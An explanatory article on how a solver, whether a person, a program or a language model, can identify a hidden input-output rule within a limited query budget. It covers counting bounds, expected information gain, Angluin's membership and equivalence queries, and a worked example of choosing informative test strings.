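# Finding a hidden input-output rule with a limited number of queries

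## What the solver is asked to do and what can vary

In a hidden-rule task, a solver submits inputs, reads the outputs that a hidden rule produces, and has to state or apply the rule before its turns run out. The solver may be a person, an ordinary computer program or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Psychologists have used such tasks to study how people test their ideas at least since Peter Wason's number game of 1960. Computer scientists meet the same problem in programming by example, where software works out what a user wants from a few examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to reformat it. Researchers now also give hidden rules to language models to measure how well the models infer from examples and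 test hypotheses.

In a small game of this kind, the hidden rule swaps the first and last letters of a string and leaves the rest in place. The solver submits `abc`, `cab` and `dog`, and gets back `cba`, `bac` and `god`. It answers that the rule reverses the string, which fits all three results but is wrong, so it loses. The two rules give the same output for every three-letter string, but they can differ on longer ones such as `stone`, which reversal turns into `enots` and the hidden rule turns into `etons`.

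The first two pairs come from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where they illustrate how a learner might infer reversal. That inference is reasonable, but many other rules also fit. All four rules below fit the three answers and agree on every other three-letter string, but each gives a different output for a four-letter string such as `lamp`.

| Candidate rule | Output for `cab` | Output for `lamp` |
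|---|---|---|
| Reverse the whole string | `bac` | `pmal` |
| Swap the first and last letters | `bac` | `paml` |
| Reverse the first three letters, keep the rest | `bac` | `malp` |
| Reverse strings of odd length, leave the others alone | `bac` | `lamp` |

Adding more rows would never be enough to settle the rule because, as Chan and Cotterell point out, any finite set of examples agrees with infinitely many programs, which give different outputs on untried inputs. The solver therefore needs a way to favour some rules over others before the first query. This can be a restricted list of candidates or a prior, meaning a degree of plausibility that each rule has in advance. The solver in the game had a prior of sorts, since reversal is probably the first rule most people would think of, but in this case it favoured the wrong rule.

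### The task and its vocabulary

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, define the task in a way that covers most versions of it. The hidden rule is a function *f* from a set *X* of permitted inputs to a set *Y* of outputs. On turn *t* the solver picks an input *x*ₜ from *X* and receives the output *f*(*x*ₜ). One input submitted and answered is a query. The turn budget *T* is the largest number of turns, and before each query the solver can consult the history, the list of all earlier inputs with their outputs. Then comes the final answer. In this version the solver has to apply the rule: it predicts the outputs for a set of new inputs, none of them among its queries, and learns after each prediction whether it was right. Other tasks ask for the rule itself, in words or as a program. (How to turn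 either kind of answer into a score is a problem of its own.)

Two assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that the same input always gets the same output, which makes repeating a query pointless. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) includes this assumption in its definition. The second is that the output depends only on the current input, which is not true in some games. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adapted one such game, the card game Eleusis, in which the solver plays a card and learns whether a secret rule accepts it. The rule may require each card to rank higher than the last accepted one. The input is then the new card together with the row already on the table. The solver cannot choose this input freely, because it holds only twelve cards at a time and has to build on the existing row.

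A hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden rule. The hypotheses that agree with every answer so far are the surviving hypotheses. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, gave this set the name that the technical literature still uses, the version space, and described a method that keeps track of it: each new example strikes out the candidates that conflict with it. (Mitchell's setting was a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.)

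A query is wasted if all surviving hypotheses predict the same answer, because that answer can't rule out any of them. After the three opening answers, `sun` would be wasted on the four rules in the table, because they all predict `nus`. `aaaa` would also be wasted, despite its extra letter. The four rules all predict different answers for `lamp`, so querying it would leave at most one of them.

A solver can waste a query without noticing. If reversal is the only rule it has thought of, the answer `nus` looks like a fourth success, even though it does nothing to separate reversal from rules the solver has not yet imagined. Whether a query is wasted also depends on which rules count as candidates. If every function from *X* to *Y* were a candidate, any new input would rule something out, and only a repeated query would be wasted. But no finite number of queries would then identify the rule,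 at least when *X* is infinite. The idea of a wasted query is therefore useful only with a narrower set of candidate rules.

Besides querying, a solver can often submit a proposed rule or a set of predictions, which the task marks right or wrong. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) formally distinguishes querying from guessing for rules that sort items into members and non-members of a set. In a membership query, the solver names one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the solver proposes a whole set and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the solver receives a counterexample, an item that is in one of the two sets but not the other. One of the paper's examples uses pairs of poker hands, with the rule that the first hand beats the second. Asking whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks is a membership query, and the answer is no. Proposing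 "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value" is an equivalence query. The answer is again no, and the same two hands could be the counterexample, since the first hand fits the description but still loses.

In the string game, a solver who guesses "reverse the string" might get back the counterexample `stone`, whose true output is `etons`, or a less helpful one. Angluin assumes nothing about which counterexample the solver gets, so a method has to work with any of them.

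Geng and colleagues also allow a smaller guess, about a single input. The solver submits an input with the output it expects and learns whether the pair is correct. Such a guess is never better than a plain query that returns the full output, because the solver could compare that output with its expectation and would also see the true output when the expectation was wrong.

### Design choices that change the problem

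The answer to a query may be a full output or only a yes or no. In a cipher task from Yin and colleagues, the solver can submit any text and receives the whole encrypted version. In one of the text games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), the solver submits strings over the letters a, b, c and d and learns only whether each satisfies a hidden rule. A full output can give much more information. The output for `lamp`, for example, can distinguish four rules with one query, while a yes or no can only divide the candidates into two groups.

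Zeng and colleagues print a run of this letter game that illustrates the slower pace, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as the solver. The string `a` got a yes, and the solver's first hypothesis was that accepted strings end in a. It then tried `b`, `c`, `d`, `ab` and `ba`, which all got a no. Since `ba` ends in a, this ruled out the first hypothesis. The second was that accepted strings start and end in a. `aa` and `aba` got a yes, as this predicted, but so did `ac`, and the solver moved to the rule that accepted strings have more a's than b's. Three further queries (`baa` yes, `abba` no, `cad` yes) fitted this rule, which was correct. However, the twelve answers also fit "more a's than b's, in a string of at most three letters", because no accepted string was longer than that.

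Tasks also differ in whether the solver may stop early. Yin and colleagues start the final test only when the exploration turns have run out, so a solver that is sure of the rule after three queries must keep querying. Geng and colleagues let the solver stop in any round and state its conclusion. A solver that may stop early needs a way to decide when to stop. The algorithm of Chan and Cotterell stops as soon as one group of programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs holds more than half of the total probability, so it can stop with only slightly better than an even chance of being right.

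Budgets also differ in what they count. *InteractBench* (2026), a collection of interactive programming-contest problems, allows for budgets that count queries, rounds of exchange or calls to the grader. A budget may be a fixed limit or a penalty that grows with use. Battleday and colleagues do not penalise exploration within the step limit, and many of their games add a sandbox for experiments with a separate and much larger limit. In the Hugging Face card game, the solver loses a point for every turn that passes before a correct guess. An extra query to confirm the rule slightly lowers the score in the card game but not in Battleday and colleagues' games, so a sensible solver would behave differently in the two.

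The penalty for a wrong guess also varies. There is none in the number game in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the solver states its current guess before every test and play runs for 45 turns regardless. In the card game, each wrong guess loses two points, and the round ends if the score falls to zero. Under what Angluin calls exact identification, the solver gets only one guess, "and that guess must be exactly right."

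Many tasks let the solver guess more than once, within a limit. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets the solver continue after an incorrect guess, up to a limit of twenty turns. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), in which solvers reconstruct hidden Python functions, normally allows two checked guesses and returns a counterexample when one fails. Because a failed guess also provides evidence, a solver may do well to use the first of its two guesses on a rule it only half believes, which would be foolish if it had a single final guess.

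The last choice is whether the solver starts with any examples. In the cipher task it gets only a description of the task, while Wei and colleagues give it ten input-output pairs. Starting examples often help, but they can also steer the solver's guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues open each game with one triple of numbers, picked so that several rules fit it. For instance, the numbers in the triple 79, 43, 31 are all prime, never increase, are all positive and include a prime, and any one of those four descriptions might be the hidden rule.

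Bertolazzi and colleagues go further and pick examples that suggest too narrow a rule. When the hidden category is animals, the three opening items may all be vertebrates, and a solver that settles on "vertebrates" will get a yes for every vertebrate it proposes. The hidden function's name can also serve as a hint. Wei and colleagues prepared one version of their task in which the solver sees this name, which may be as revealing as `is_palindrome`, and another in which every function has the same uninformative name.

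### Choosing inputs and receiving them

In much of the research on learning rules from examples, the solver makes no queries and has to find the rule from a fixed list of inputs and outputs. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents explore, calls this passive rule learning and contrasts it with tasks in which the solver constructs its own probes. Geng and colleagues define both versions for the same hidden functions. In one, the solver sees only randomly drawn inputs with their outputs. In the other, it starts with such a set and then makes its own queries.

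Working from a fixed list of examples and choosing one's own inputs require different abilities. Reversing a string and swapping its first and last letters give the same result on three-letter strings. If the fixed list contains only such strings, the solver cannot tell the two rules apart, and picking the wrong one is more bad luck than lack of skill. A solver that chooses its own inputs can submit `lamp`, which distinguishes the rules, and is responsible if it never tries such an input.

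In a halfway case, the solver chooses its inputs but sees no answers until it has submitted all of them. Yin and colleagues use this arrangement as a comparison. The solver can still plan a varied set of inputs, but it can't use one answer to choose the next query.

A solver that freely chooses its inputs may do badly in such a game because it chose queries whose answers could not separate the hidden rule from the alternatives. It may also have received answers that did separate them, but drawn the wrong conclusion. Or it may have committed at the wrong time, either while other rules still fit the answers and turns remained, or so late that the penalty for delay outweighed the benefit of another query.

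The first and third descriptions fit the opening game about equally well. The solver's three-letter strings were poor queries, and it announced its rule without trying a fourth. Changing the task design can help distinguish these explanations. Giving the solver a fixed list of examples removes its choice of queries, and requiring it to use every turn prevents it from stopping too soon.

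## How few queries can be enough

A solver that fails to find the rule after ten queries may have chosen them badly, or ten may have been too few for any solver. To tell which, we need to know roughly the smallest number of queries that could have identified the rule.

### Counting sequences of answers

Suppose there are *N* candidate rules and every query gets one of *k* possible answers. After *T* queries, the solver has seen one of at most *k*ᵀ sequences of answers. If two rules produce the same sequence, the solver can't tell which of them is hidden. To be sure of identifying every rule, it therefore needs *k*ᵀ to be at least *N*, so *T* must be at least the logarithm of *N* to base *k*, rounded up. This holds even if the solver chooses each query based on earlier answers, because those choices depend only on the answers. The bound applies to the worst case, and a lucky solver may identify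 some rules with fewer queries.

For example, the rule might be "1 if *x* is greater than *t*, otherwise 0", where *t* is a whole number from 0 to 999. Nine yes-or-no queries can produce only 512 different sequences of answers and ten can produce 1,024, so the bound for these 1,000 thresholds is ten. The solver can meet this bound by halving the set of candidates with each query. Querying *x* = 500 leaves 500 candidates, whatever the answer. The next query leaves 250, and the remaining eight leave at most 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

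*BBQ-Bench*, a set of twenty hidden functions that Wu, Zhang and Zhang built during a research programme in autumn 2025, includes such a rule with *t* = 58. Google's Gemini 3 Pro inferred that the output never falls as *x* grows, then searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. A solver with no upper limit on *t* can first double its input until the output changes. Here, the queries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 would narrow *t* to between 32 and 63, and five halvings would then find it, for a total of twelve queries.

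Now suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, and each works like a password check, with an output of yes for one input, different for each rule, and no for everything else. The counting bound is again ten queries, but the solver may need 999. Angluin proves this with an adversary, an imagined opponent that does not fix the rule in advance and answers no for as long as it can. Each no removes one candidate, so two are left after 998 queries. If all the passwords are equally likely, a solver that tries them one by one needs about 500 queries on average.

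The counting bound is only a minimum, and some families of rules need far more queries. Thresholds reach the bound because some query always splits the remaining hypotheses about evenly, whereas with passwords no query does so until very few hypotheses are left. Many families lie in between. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, considers *m* points on a circle and a hidden straight line, where each query reveals which side of the line a point is on. Some lines cut off a single point, or none, and the solver may have to query all *m* points to identify them. But if every possible division of the points is equally likely, the average number of queries needed is only of the order of log *m*.

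### When one answer contains the whole rule

When the outputs are numbers, one query can sometimes replace several. One of the functions in *BBQ-Bench* is *f*(*x*) = 6*x*³ − 9*x*² + 2*x* + 3. Gemini 3 Pro found it in four queries, which Wu and colleagues call the minimum for a cubic, but one can be enough. For *x* = 1000 the output is 5,991,002,003, and the coefficients can be worked out from its groups of three digits, starting from the right. The groups 003 and 002 give 3 and 2. The group 991 could mean a coefficient of 991, or −9 with 1 borrowed from the group to its left. If large coefficients are impossible, it must be −9, and adding the borrowed 1 back to the leading 5 gives 6.

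To read the answer this way, the solver must know in advance that the function is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients from −499 to 499, but it need not know the degree. There are almost a trillion such cubics, and each gives a different output for 1000. The query therefore has as many possible answers as there are candidates, so the counting bound is one query.

Identifying the cubic takes four queries if its coefficients can be any numbers. After three queries, at *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the solver could add any multiple of (*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)(*x* − *x*₃) to its rule without changing any of the answers. For instance, if it has tried 0, 1 and 2, 7*x*³ − 12*x*² + 4*x* + 3 fits as well as the true cubic. Both have small whole-number coefficients, so a single query at 1000 would have distinguished them when three queries at small inputs did not. But the query at 1000 is ambiguous without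 the limit on the coefficients, since 6*x*³ − 9*x*² + 3*x* − 997 gives the same output there. If the coefficients are non-negative whole numbers of unknown size, two queries are enough. The first gives *f*(1), which is the sum of the coefficients, so no coefficient is larger than *f*(1). A second query at any input larger than *f*(1) then separates them, as 1000 did here.

The same trick can find 3*a* − 10*b* + 5*c* in one query. Setting *a* = 1, *b* = 1,000 and *c* = 1,000,000 returns 4,990,003, from which a solver can read the coefficients 3, −10 and 5. Gemini 3 Pro found this rule in three queries, again supposedly the minimum.

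None of this tests the assumptions. A function that follows the cubic for even inputs and returns 0 for odd ones would also give 5,991,002,003. To check the form, the solver has to predict the output for another input, say 1,634 for *x* = 7, and then query it. Four queries don't test the form either, because some polynomial of degree three or less passes through any four points. The fifth query is the first that could rule out a cubic with unrestricted coefficients. Gemini 3 Pro did have a hint after four queries, since arbitrary outputs would rarely lead to small whole-number coefficients, but that hint is useful only to a solver that already expects simple rules.

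### Minimum queries for ciphers, circuits and puzzles

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues start from the counting bound to estimate the minimum number of queries for each of their six kinds of task. If a cipher always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, one query containing the whole alphabet reveals every replacement. For the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters by amounts set by a repeating keyword, they estimate two or three queries, including one to find the keyword's length. One query can be enough if the solver knows the keyword's maximum length. For example, with the keyword `lemon`, a string of twenty a's comes back as `lemonlemonlemonlemon`, and twenty letters are enough to identify any keyword of up to ten letters.

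Their word-guessing puzzle is another case where the counting bound is too low. The hidden word is one of about 5,000 eight-letter words, and the reply to a guess marks each letter in one of three ways. That allows 6,561 different replies, more than the number of words, so the bound is one guess. Yin and colleagues put the worst case at two or three, which makes sense because many words draw the same reply to any given guess.

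Some of the appendix's other figures need correcting. For circuits with four input wires and eight gates, its own formula yields about 44 trillion possible circuits and a minimum of six queries, but the appendix states about a trillion circuits and five queries. The true minimum could be lower than six, because the formula counts differently wired circuits separately even when they behave alike. For a projectile, two queries are enough. Each answer returns all the coordinates at once, so two time points fix the starting position and velocity in each direction. The appendix gives three or four queries because there are four unknown quantities.

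The appendix also states, incorrectly, that a solver never needs more queries than the number of examples a helpful teacher would have to show it. For the password rules, the teacher only has to show the one accepted input, but the solver may need *N* − 1 queries to find it.

These slips don't affect the simple ciphers, where the minimum is far below the ten turns allowed. Yin and colleagues propose scoring efficiency as the minimum divided by the number of turns used, with zero for a failure. But their models have to use every turn, so even a perfect model could score no more than 0.1 on a one-query cipher.

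### Choosing the most informative query

A solver rarely has a complete plan, so it needs a way to compare the queries it could make next. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the solver's current uncertainty, or entropy, minus its average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability. Entropy is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over the possible rules, where *p* is the probability of each rule. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For example, four rules fitted the opening string game. If the solver gives "reverse the whole string" a probability of 1/2, "swap the first and last letters" 1/4, and "reverse the first three letters" and "reverse only strings of odd length" 1/8 each, its entropy is 1.75 bits.

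For the query `stone`, whole reversal and odd-length reversal both predict `enots`, so that answer has a probability of 5/8. It would leave the two rules with probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5, an entropy of 0.72 bits. Either of the other answers would leave only one rule, and so no uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.75 − 5/8 × 0.72, or about 1.30 bits.

| Query | Rules that predict the same output | Probabilities of the answers | Expected gain in bits |
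|---|---|---|---|
| `sun` | All four | 1 | 0 |
| `noon` | All except "reverse the first three letters" | 7/8, 1/8 | 0.54 |
| `stone` | Whole reversal and odd-length reversal | 5/8, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.30 |
| `lamp` | None | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 |

A wasted query gains zero bits. `noon` has as many letters as `lamp` but gains less than a third as much, because it reads the same backwards. The measure also explains the gap between thresholds and passwords. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the best first query for a threshold gains one bit, while any first query for a password gains about 0.011 bits.

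The greedy rule is to make the query with the largest expected gain, update the probabilities, and repeat. For yes-or-no answers, this means choosing the query that splits the total probability most evenly. The rule is sensible but not always best, because it maximizes only the gain from the next query. Dasgupta explains that the candidates may form several clusters that are each easy to search by halving. Finding the right cluster first can then take fewer queries overall, even if the first queries remove fewer candidates. He describes a family in which identifying the right candidate among 201 with very unequal probabilities takes, on average, fewer than three queries under the best plan and at least 50 under the greedy rule.

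Dasgupta proved that the greedy rule's average number of queries is at most 4 ln(1/*p*) times the best possible average, where *p* is the probability of the least likely candidate. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, this factor is about 28. *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) lowered the factor to ln *N* + 1 for *N* equally likely candidates, or about 8 when *N* is 1,000. Both factors are worst-case bounds, and for thresholds the greedy rule is optimal. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (2009) extends the approach to queries that take different amounts of time, money or effort. The solver then picks the query with the largest reduction per unit of the resource used.

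Computing the best plan is hard in general. A complete plan specifies the next query after every possible sequence of answers, so it forms a branching diagram called a decision tree. In *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved that finding the best tree belongs to a large class of problems with no known fast general method, and that a fast method for this one would solve them all. The proof, outlined in notes from Ohio Wesleyan University, starts from a puzzle already known to be hard. Given a collection of three-element sets, one must choose some of them so that each element appears in exactly one chosen set. Each set becomes a query, "is the hidden object one of these three?", and a good enough plan exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Adler and Heeringa showed that even getting within some small fixed percentage of the best plan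 is hard in the same sense. These results concern arbitrary lists of candidates and queries, and a particular family may still have an easy plan, as the thresholds do.

Even the greedy rule can require too much computation, since the solver has to count the surviving hypotheses on each side of every possible split. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) estimates the two counts with an approximate counting program and picks the input for which the smaller count is largest. The paper gives a total of roughly log₂ *N* queries, assuming a nearly even split is always available.

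Recent work on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description or examples, deals with the problem by sampling candidate programs. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 32 candidates for each task. They discarded those that failed the given example, ran the rest on a list of test inputs, and merged programs that gave the same output on every input. They then queried the input that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case. On 149 Python tasks with ten test inputs each, and with GPT-4.1 supplying the answers, this took 164 queries, against 198 with inputs picked at random. The share of tasks solved was almost the same, at 85.9% and 84.6%.

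The saving looks modest because the random method was already quite good. It picked only among inputs on which the surviving programs disagreed, so every query eliminated at least one of them, and it needed 1.3 queries per task. With so few candidates, avoiding queries that eliminate nothing seems to bring most of the benefit. However, Lee and colleagues kept only tasks whose candidates included both a correct and an incorrect program. They also used GPT-4.1's predictions as answers instead of true outputs, so a wrong prediction could eliminate the right program.

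Chan and Cotterell query the real hidden function and use a language model to supply the candidate programs and their prior probabilities. Suppose the programs that behave like the hidden one start with a total probability of *p*, at most 1/2, and no answer ever has a predicted probability above 1/2. The algorithm stops after at most log₂(1/(2*p*)) queries, rounded down, plus one. That is nine queries if *p* is one in a thousand and 19 if it is one in a million, so making the rule a thousand times less probable adds only ten queries to the limit. By comparison, a solver that receives random examples needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of exposing a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

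The condition on the answers matters. When guessing a password, the answer "no" starts with a probability of 0.999, and the general form of the bound then exceeds the number of passwords. In practice, on *CodeARC*'s hidden Python functions, the method beat most of the language models tested working alone, by up to 22 percentage points, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

### What a guess with a counterexample adds

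Guessing the rule can avoid the problem that passwords cause. Suppose the solver can make Angluin's equivalence queries, which return a counterexample when the proposed rule is wrong, and can propose any rule, including one that isn't among the candidates. It can then propose the rule that gives, for every input, the answer most surviving hypotheses give. If that rule is wrong, the majority was mistaken on the counterexample, so the solver can rule out at least half of the hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, nine wrong guesses leave only one.

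For passwords, the majority answer is no for every input. The only possible counterexample to "always no" is the password itself, so one guess replaces 999 queries. This advantage disappears if the solver may propose only actual candidates, because the counterexample to a wrong password may be that same password, which rules out no other candidate.

Counterexamples can also help a great deal when every guess must be one of the candidate rules. Imagine a lamp with 40 switches that lights when all the switches in at least one of several hidden groups are on. Angluin's method for such rules starts with the guess that the lamp never lights. The counterexample is a setting that lights it, perhaps with switches 2, 5, 9 and 30 on. The solver turns these off one at a time, leaving a switch off if the lamp stays lit and turning it back on otherwise. The switches still on at the end, say 2 and 9, form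 one of the hidden groups. The solver adds this group to its guess and asks again.

With *m* groups and *n* switches, the method takes at most *m* + 1 guesses and *mn* ordinary queries. For 21 groups and 40 switches, that is at most 862 in total. Angluin also constructs a family of rules of this size for which every method needs more than a million queries in the worst case if the response to a wrong guess is only "no", without a counterexample.

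Her best-known result, from 1987, concerns finite automata. These are machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. Identifying an automaton with ordinary queries alone can be impractical. An automaton that accepts only one password of ten binary digits needs just twelve states, but finding the password can take 1,023 queries. (This contradicts another figure in Yin and colleagues' appendix, where the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of letters.) Angluin (1990) also proved, in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, that no method using only guesses can identify every automaton in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

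A solver that can use both kinds of query needs only polynomial time. The L* method, described in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, sorts the beginnings of strings into groups. Two beginnings stay in the same group as long as every ending tried so far gets the same answer after both. Each group becomes one state of the proposed automaton. A counterexample leads to an ending that separates two beginnings the solver had grouped together, which adds at least one state. If the smallest correct automaton has *n* states, the solver therefore needs at most *n* guesses. The number of ordinary queries depends on *n*, the size of the alphabet and the length of the counterexamples, so a teacher who returns needlessly long ones makes the work harder.

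### When infinitely many rules still fit

The counts so far are for either a finite list of candidates or a restricted family. Two answers can also be enough to identify a rule in an infinite family. If *t* can be any whole number from 0 upwards, the answers 0 for *x* = 58 and 1 for *x* = 59 still prove that the threshold is 58. Every other threshold also has a pair of answers that only it fits.

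If the hidden rule could be any program and there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite set of answers can single it out, because a program that differs from it on just one untried string would fit the same answers. The same holds for finite automata if the solver has no limit on the number of states. Infinitely many of the sets that automata can recognise match any finite list of yes-or-no answers, according to a lecture page from the University of Warsaw.

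A solver then has to rely on its prior, so its success depends partly on how plausible the hidden rule is under that prior. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm returns a wrong program exactly when some group of programs that behave alike agrees with every answer received and had a higher prior probability than the right group. In the opening string game, reversal met both conditions.

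## Choosing inputs for a string rule: case, spaces, length and order

The solver in the opening string game lost because all its queries had three letters. Length is only one of the features a string rule can depend on. For example, a hidden rule might reverse the string, delete spaces, move each lower-case letter forward by one (z becomes a), and leave capitals, digits and punctuation unchanged. This rule turns `Hi you` into `vpzjH`.

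A solver that queries single letters tries `a`, `b`, `c` and `z`, and gets `b`, `c`, `d` and `a`. It learns that lower-case letters move forward by one and that the alphabet wraps round. A solver that queries mixed strings tries only two, `abz` and `Ab c`, and gets `acb` and `dcA`.

### Which hypotheses survive

Suppose that both solvers have the same eleven hypotheses in mind.

| Name | What it does | Output for `abz` |
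|---|---|---|
| Reverse only | Reverses the string | `zba` |
| Swap neighbours | Swaps a with b, c with d, and so on | `bay` |
| No wrap | Moves lower-case letters forward by one, except z | `bcz` |
| Plain shift | Moves lower-case letters forward by one, with z becoming a | `bca` |
| Growing shift | Moves a lower-case letter by one in first place, by two in second place, and so on | `bdc` |
| Shift and sort | Applies the plain shift, then sorts the result alphabetically | `abc` |
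| Capitals too | Like the hidden rule, but also moves capitals forward | `acb` |
| Keep spaces | Like the hidden rule, but leaves spaces in | `acb` |
| No repeats | Like the hidden rule, but drops any letter already in the output | `acb` |
| Sort backwards | Like the hidden rule, but sorts the letters from z to a before the shift instead of reversing them | `acb` |
| Hidden rule | As described above | `acb` |

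The next table follows each solver through its queries.

| Query | Answer | Ruled out | Surviving hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-letter solver** | | | |
| `a` | `b` | Reverse only | The other ten |
| `b` | `c` | Swap neighbours | The other nine |
| `c` | `d` | None (wasted query) | The same nine |
| `z` | `a` | No wrap | Plain shift, Growing shift, Shift and sort, Capitals too, Keep spaces, No repeats, Sort backwards, Hidden rule |
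| **Mixed-string solver** | | | |
| `abz` | `acb` | Reverse only, Swap neighbours, No wrap, Plain shift, Growing shift, Shift and sort | Capitals too, Keep spaces, No repeats, Sort backwards, Hidden rule |
| `Ab c` | `dcA` | Capitals too, Keep spaces | No repeats, Sort backwards, Hidden rule |

The single-letter solver has eight hypotheses left, and querying another lower-case letter would not eliminate any of them. The mixed-string solver has three left after half as many queries, but its two strings are not enough to identify the hidden rule. Both strings are in alphabetical order, so reversing them gives the same result as sorting them from z to a. Neither string repeats a letter, so they also can't show whether the rule removes repeats. The query `baa` would distinguish the three hypotheses, because the hidden rule gives `bbc`, Sort backwards gives `cbb` and No repeats gives `bc`.

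Even then, the solver would have repeated the mistake from the opening game, because `abz`, `baa` and `Ab c` without its space all have three letters. With the shift added, the three rivals from that game (swap the first and last letters, reverse only the first three, reverse only strings with an odd number of letters) would fit all three answers. `lamp` separates them again, since the hidden rule gives `qnbm` and the rivals give `qbnm`, `nbmq` and `mbnq`.

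Two better-chosen strings would have done all of this. The answer to `zebra` is `bscfa`, which rules out Sort backwards and the six hypotheses that `abz` rules out. The answer to `see  Tom`, with two spaces, is `npTfft`. This rules out Capitals, which would give `npUfft`, Keep spaces, which would give `npT  fft`, and No repeats, which would give `npTft`. Together, the two answers also rule out the three rules from the opening game.

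### What different inputs can and cannot show

A one-character string can't reveal reversal or sorting because it has only one order. It also can't reveal whether the rule removes repeated letters or shifts letters by different amounts at different positions. But it shows what the rule does to that character, with no doubt about where the character went.

A string of one repeated letter also can't show whether the rule reverses its input, because `aaaa` gives `bbbb` either way. Such strings are useful for finding shifts that depend on position, since Growing shift would turn `aaaa` into `bcde`. Palindromes can't reveal a reversal either, so `noon` becomes `oppo` under both the hidden rule and Plain shift. Strings in alphabetical order are less obviously risky, but in one of Wu and colleagues' tasks they led GPT-4.1 to mistake alphabetical rank for position in the string.

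A string of different letters in no particular order, such as `zebra`, is a good general-purpose query. If the solver knows the shift, it can follow each letter from input to output. The solver can't learn from this string how the rule treats repeated letters, so at least one other query needs to contain one.

The table below lists inputs that test other features, each with a rival rule that the input would show to be wrong. Each rival differs from the hidden rule only in the way stated.

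| Input | Hidden rule's output | Rival rule and its output |
|---|---|---|
| `AZ` | `ZA` | Moves capitals forward too: `AB` |
| `ab` after a leading space | `cb` | Deletes only spaces between letters: `cb` and a trailing space |
| `a b` | `cb` | Deletes only spaces at the ends: `c b` |
| `a  b`, with two spaces | `cb` | Shortens a double space to one and keeps single spaces: `c b` |
| `ab cd` | `edcb` | Reverses each word separately: `cbed` |
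| `a19` | `91b` | Moves digits forward too, with 9 becoming 0: `02b` |
| `a-b!` | `!c-b` | Deletes everything except letters: `cb` |
| Empty string | Empty string | Adds an x at the end: `x` |
| `zebra` (odd length) | `bscfa` | Does not shift the middle letter: `bsbfa` |
| `lamp` (even length) | `qnbm` | Does not reverse strings of even length: `mbnq` |

Spaces need more care than other characters because they are easy to miss in the output. If the rule keeps a leading space and reverses the string, the space moves to the end of the output, where it is invisible unless the task prints quotation marks or the length. Some interfaces also strip spaces from both ends of the input before applying the rule. A space between two letters avoids both problems, but it doesn't test how the rule treats spaces at the ends.

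Spaces also make length ambiguous. `Ab c` has four characters but only three letters, so whether a rule for strings of even length applies to it depends on whether spaces count. A query such as `lamp` tests even length without this ambiguity.

The empty string is usually a poor query, and it would be wasted here because all eleven hypotheses return an empty string for it. It is more useful if the rule might add fixed text to every output, or in a yes-or-no task, where it can distinguish "more a's than b's" from "at least as many a's as b's".

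Some of these inputs may not be allowed. Yin and colleagues' ciphers, for example, accept only English letters and spaces, so there is nothing to learn about digits or punctuation, and a malformed query can use up a turn. A solver that has to predict new outputs should prioritize the features it expects in the final test.

### Classes, boundaries and pairs

Software testers also have to choose a few inputs from a very large number. One method is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, whose members the program should treat alike, and try one or two from each. For string rules, the obvious classes of characters are lower-case letters, capitals, digits, spaces and punctuation marks. Testers also try boundary values, which lie at the edge of a class, because programs often treat the edges differently. For strings, these include a and z, A and Z, 0 and 9, the empty string and a string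 of one character.

A tester can usually read what the program is supposed to do, but the solver has to guess the classes. In one cipher, the code changes between m and n, so the lower-case letters form two classes. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted only single lower-case letters on this cipher. Querying `z` would show that the code changes, but not where. A string with all 26 letters would show both.

Classes and boundaries deal with features separately, but a rule may combine them. Suppose capitals move forward only when the string contains a space. Neither `Zebra` nor `ze bra` would reveal this, but `Ze bra` would. Testers call this an interaction. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a fault that occurs only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2.

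Pairwise testing is a way to find such faults without trying every combination. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe it as covering every possible pair of parameter values in at least one test. With four yes-or-no features there are 16 combinations, but five strings cover all the pairs:

| Query | Capital | Space | Repeated letter | Even number of letters | Answer |
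|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `zebra` | No | No | No | No | `bscfa` |
| `no moon` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | `oppnpo` |
| `Papa` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | `bqbP` |
| `Red fox` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | `ypgefR` |
| `We see` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | `fftfW` |

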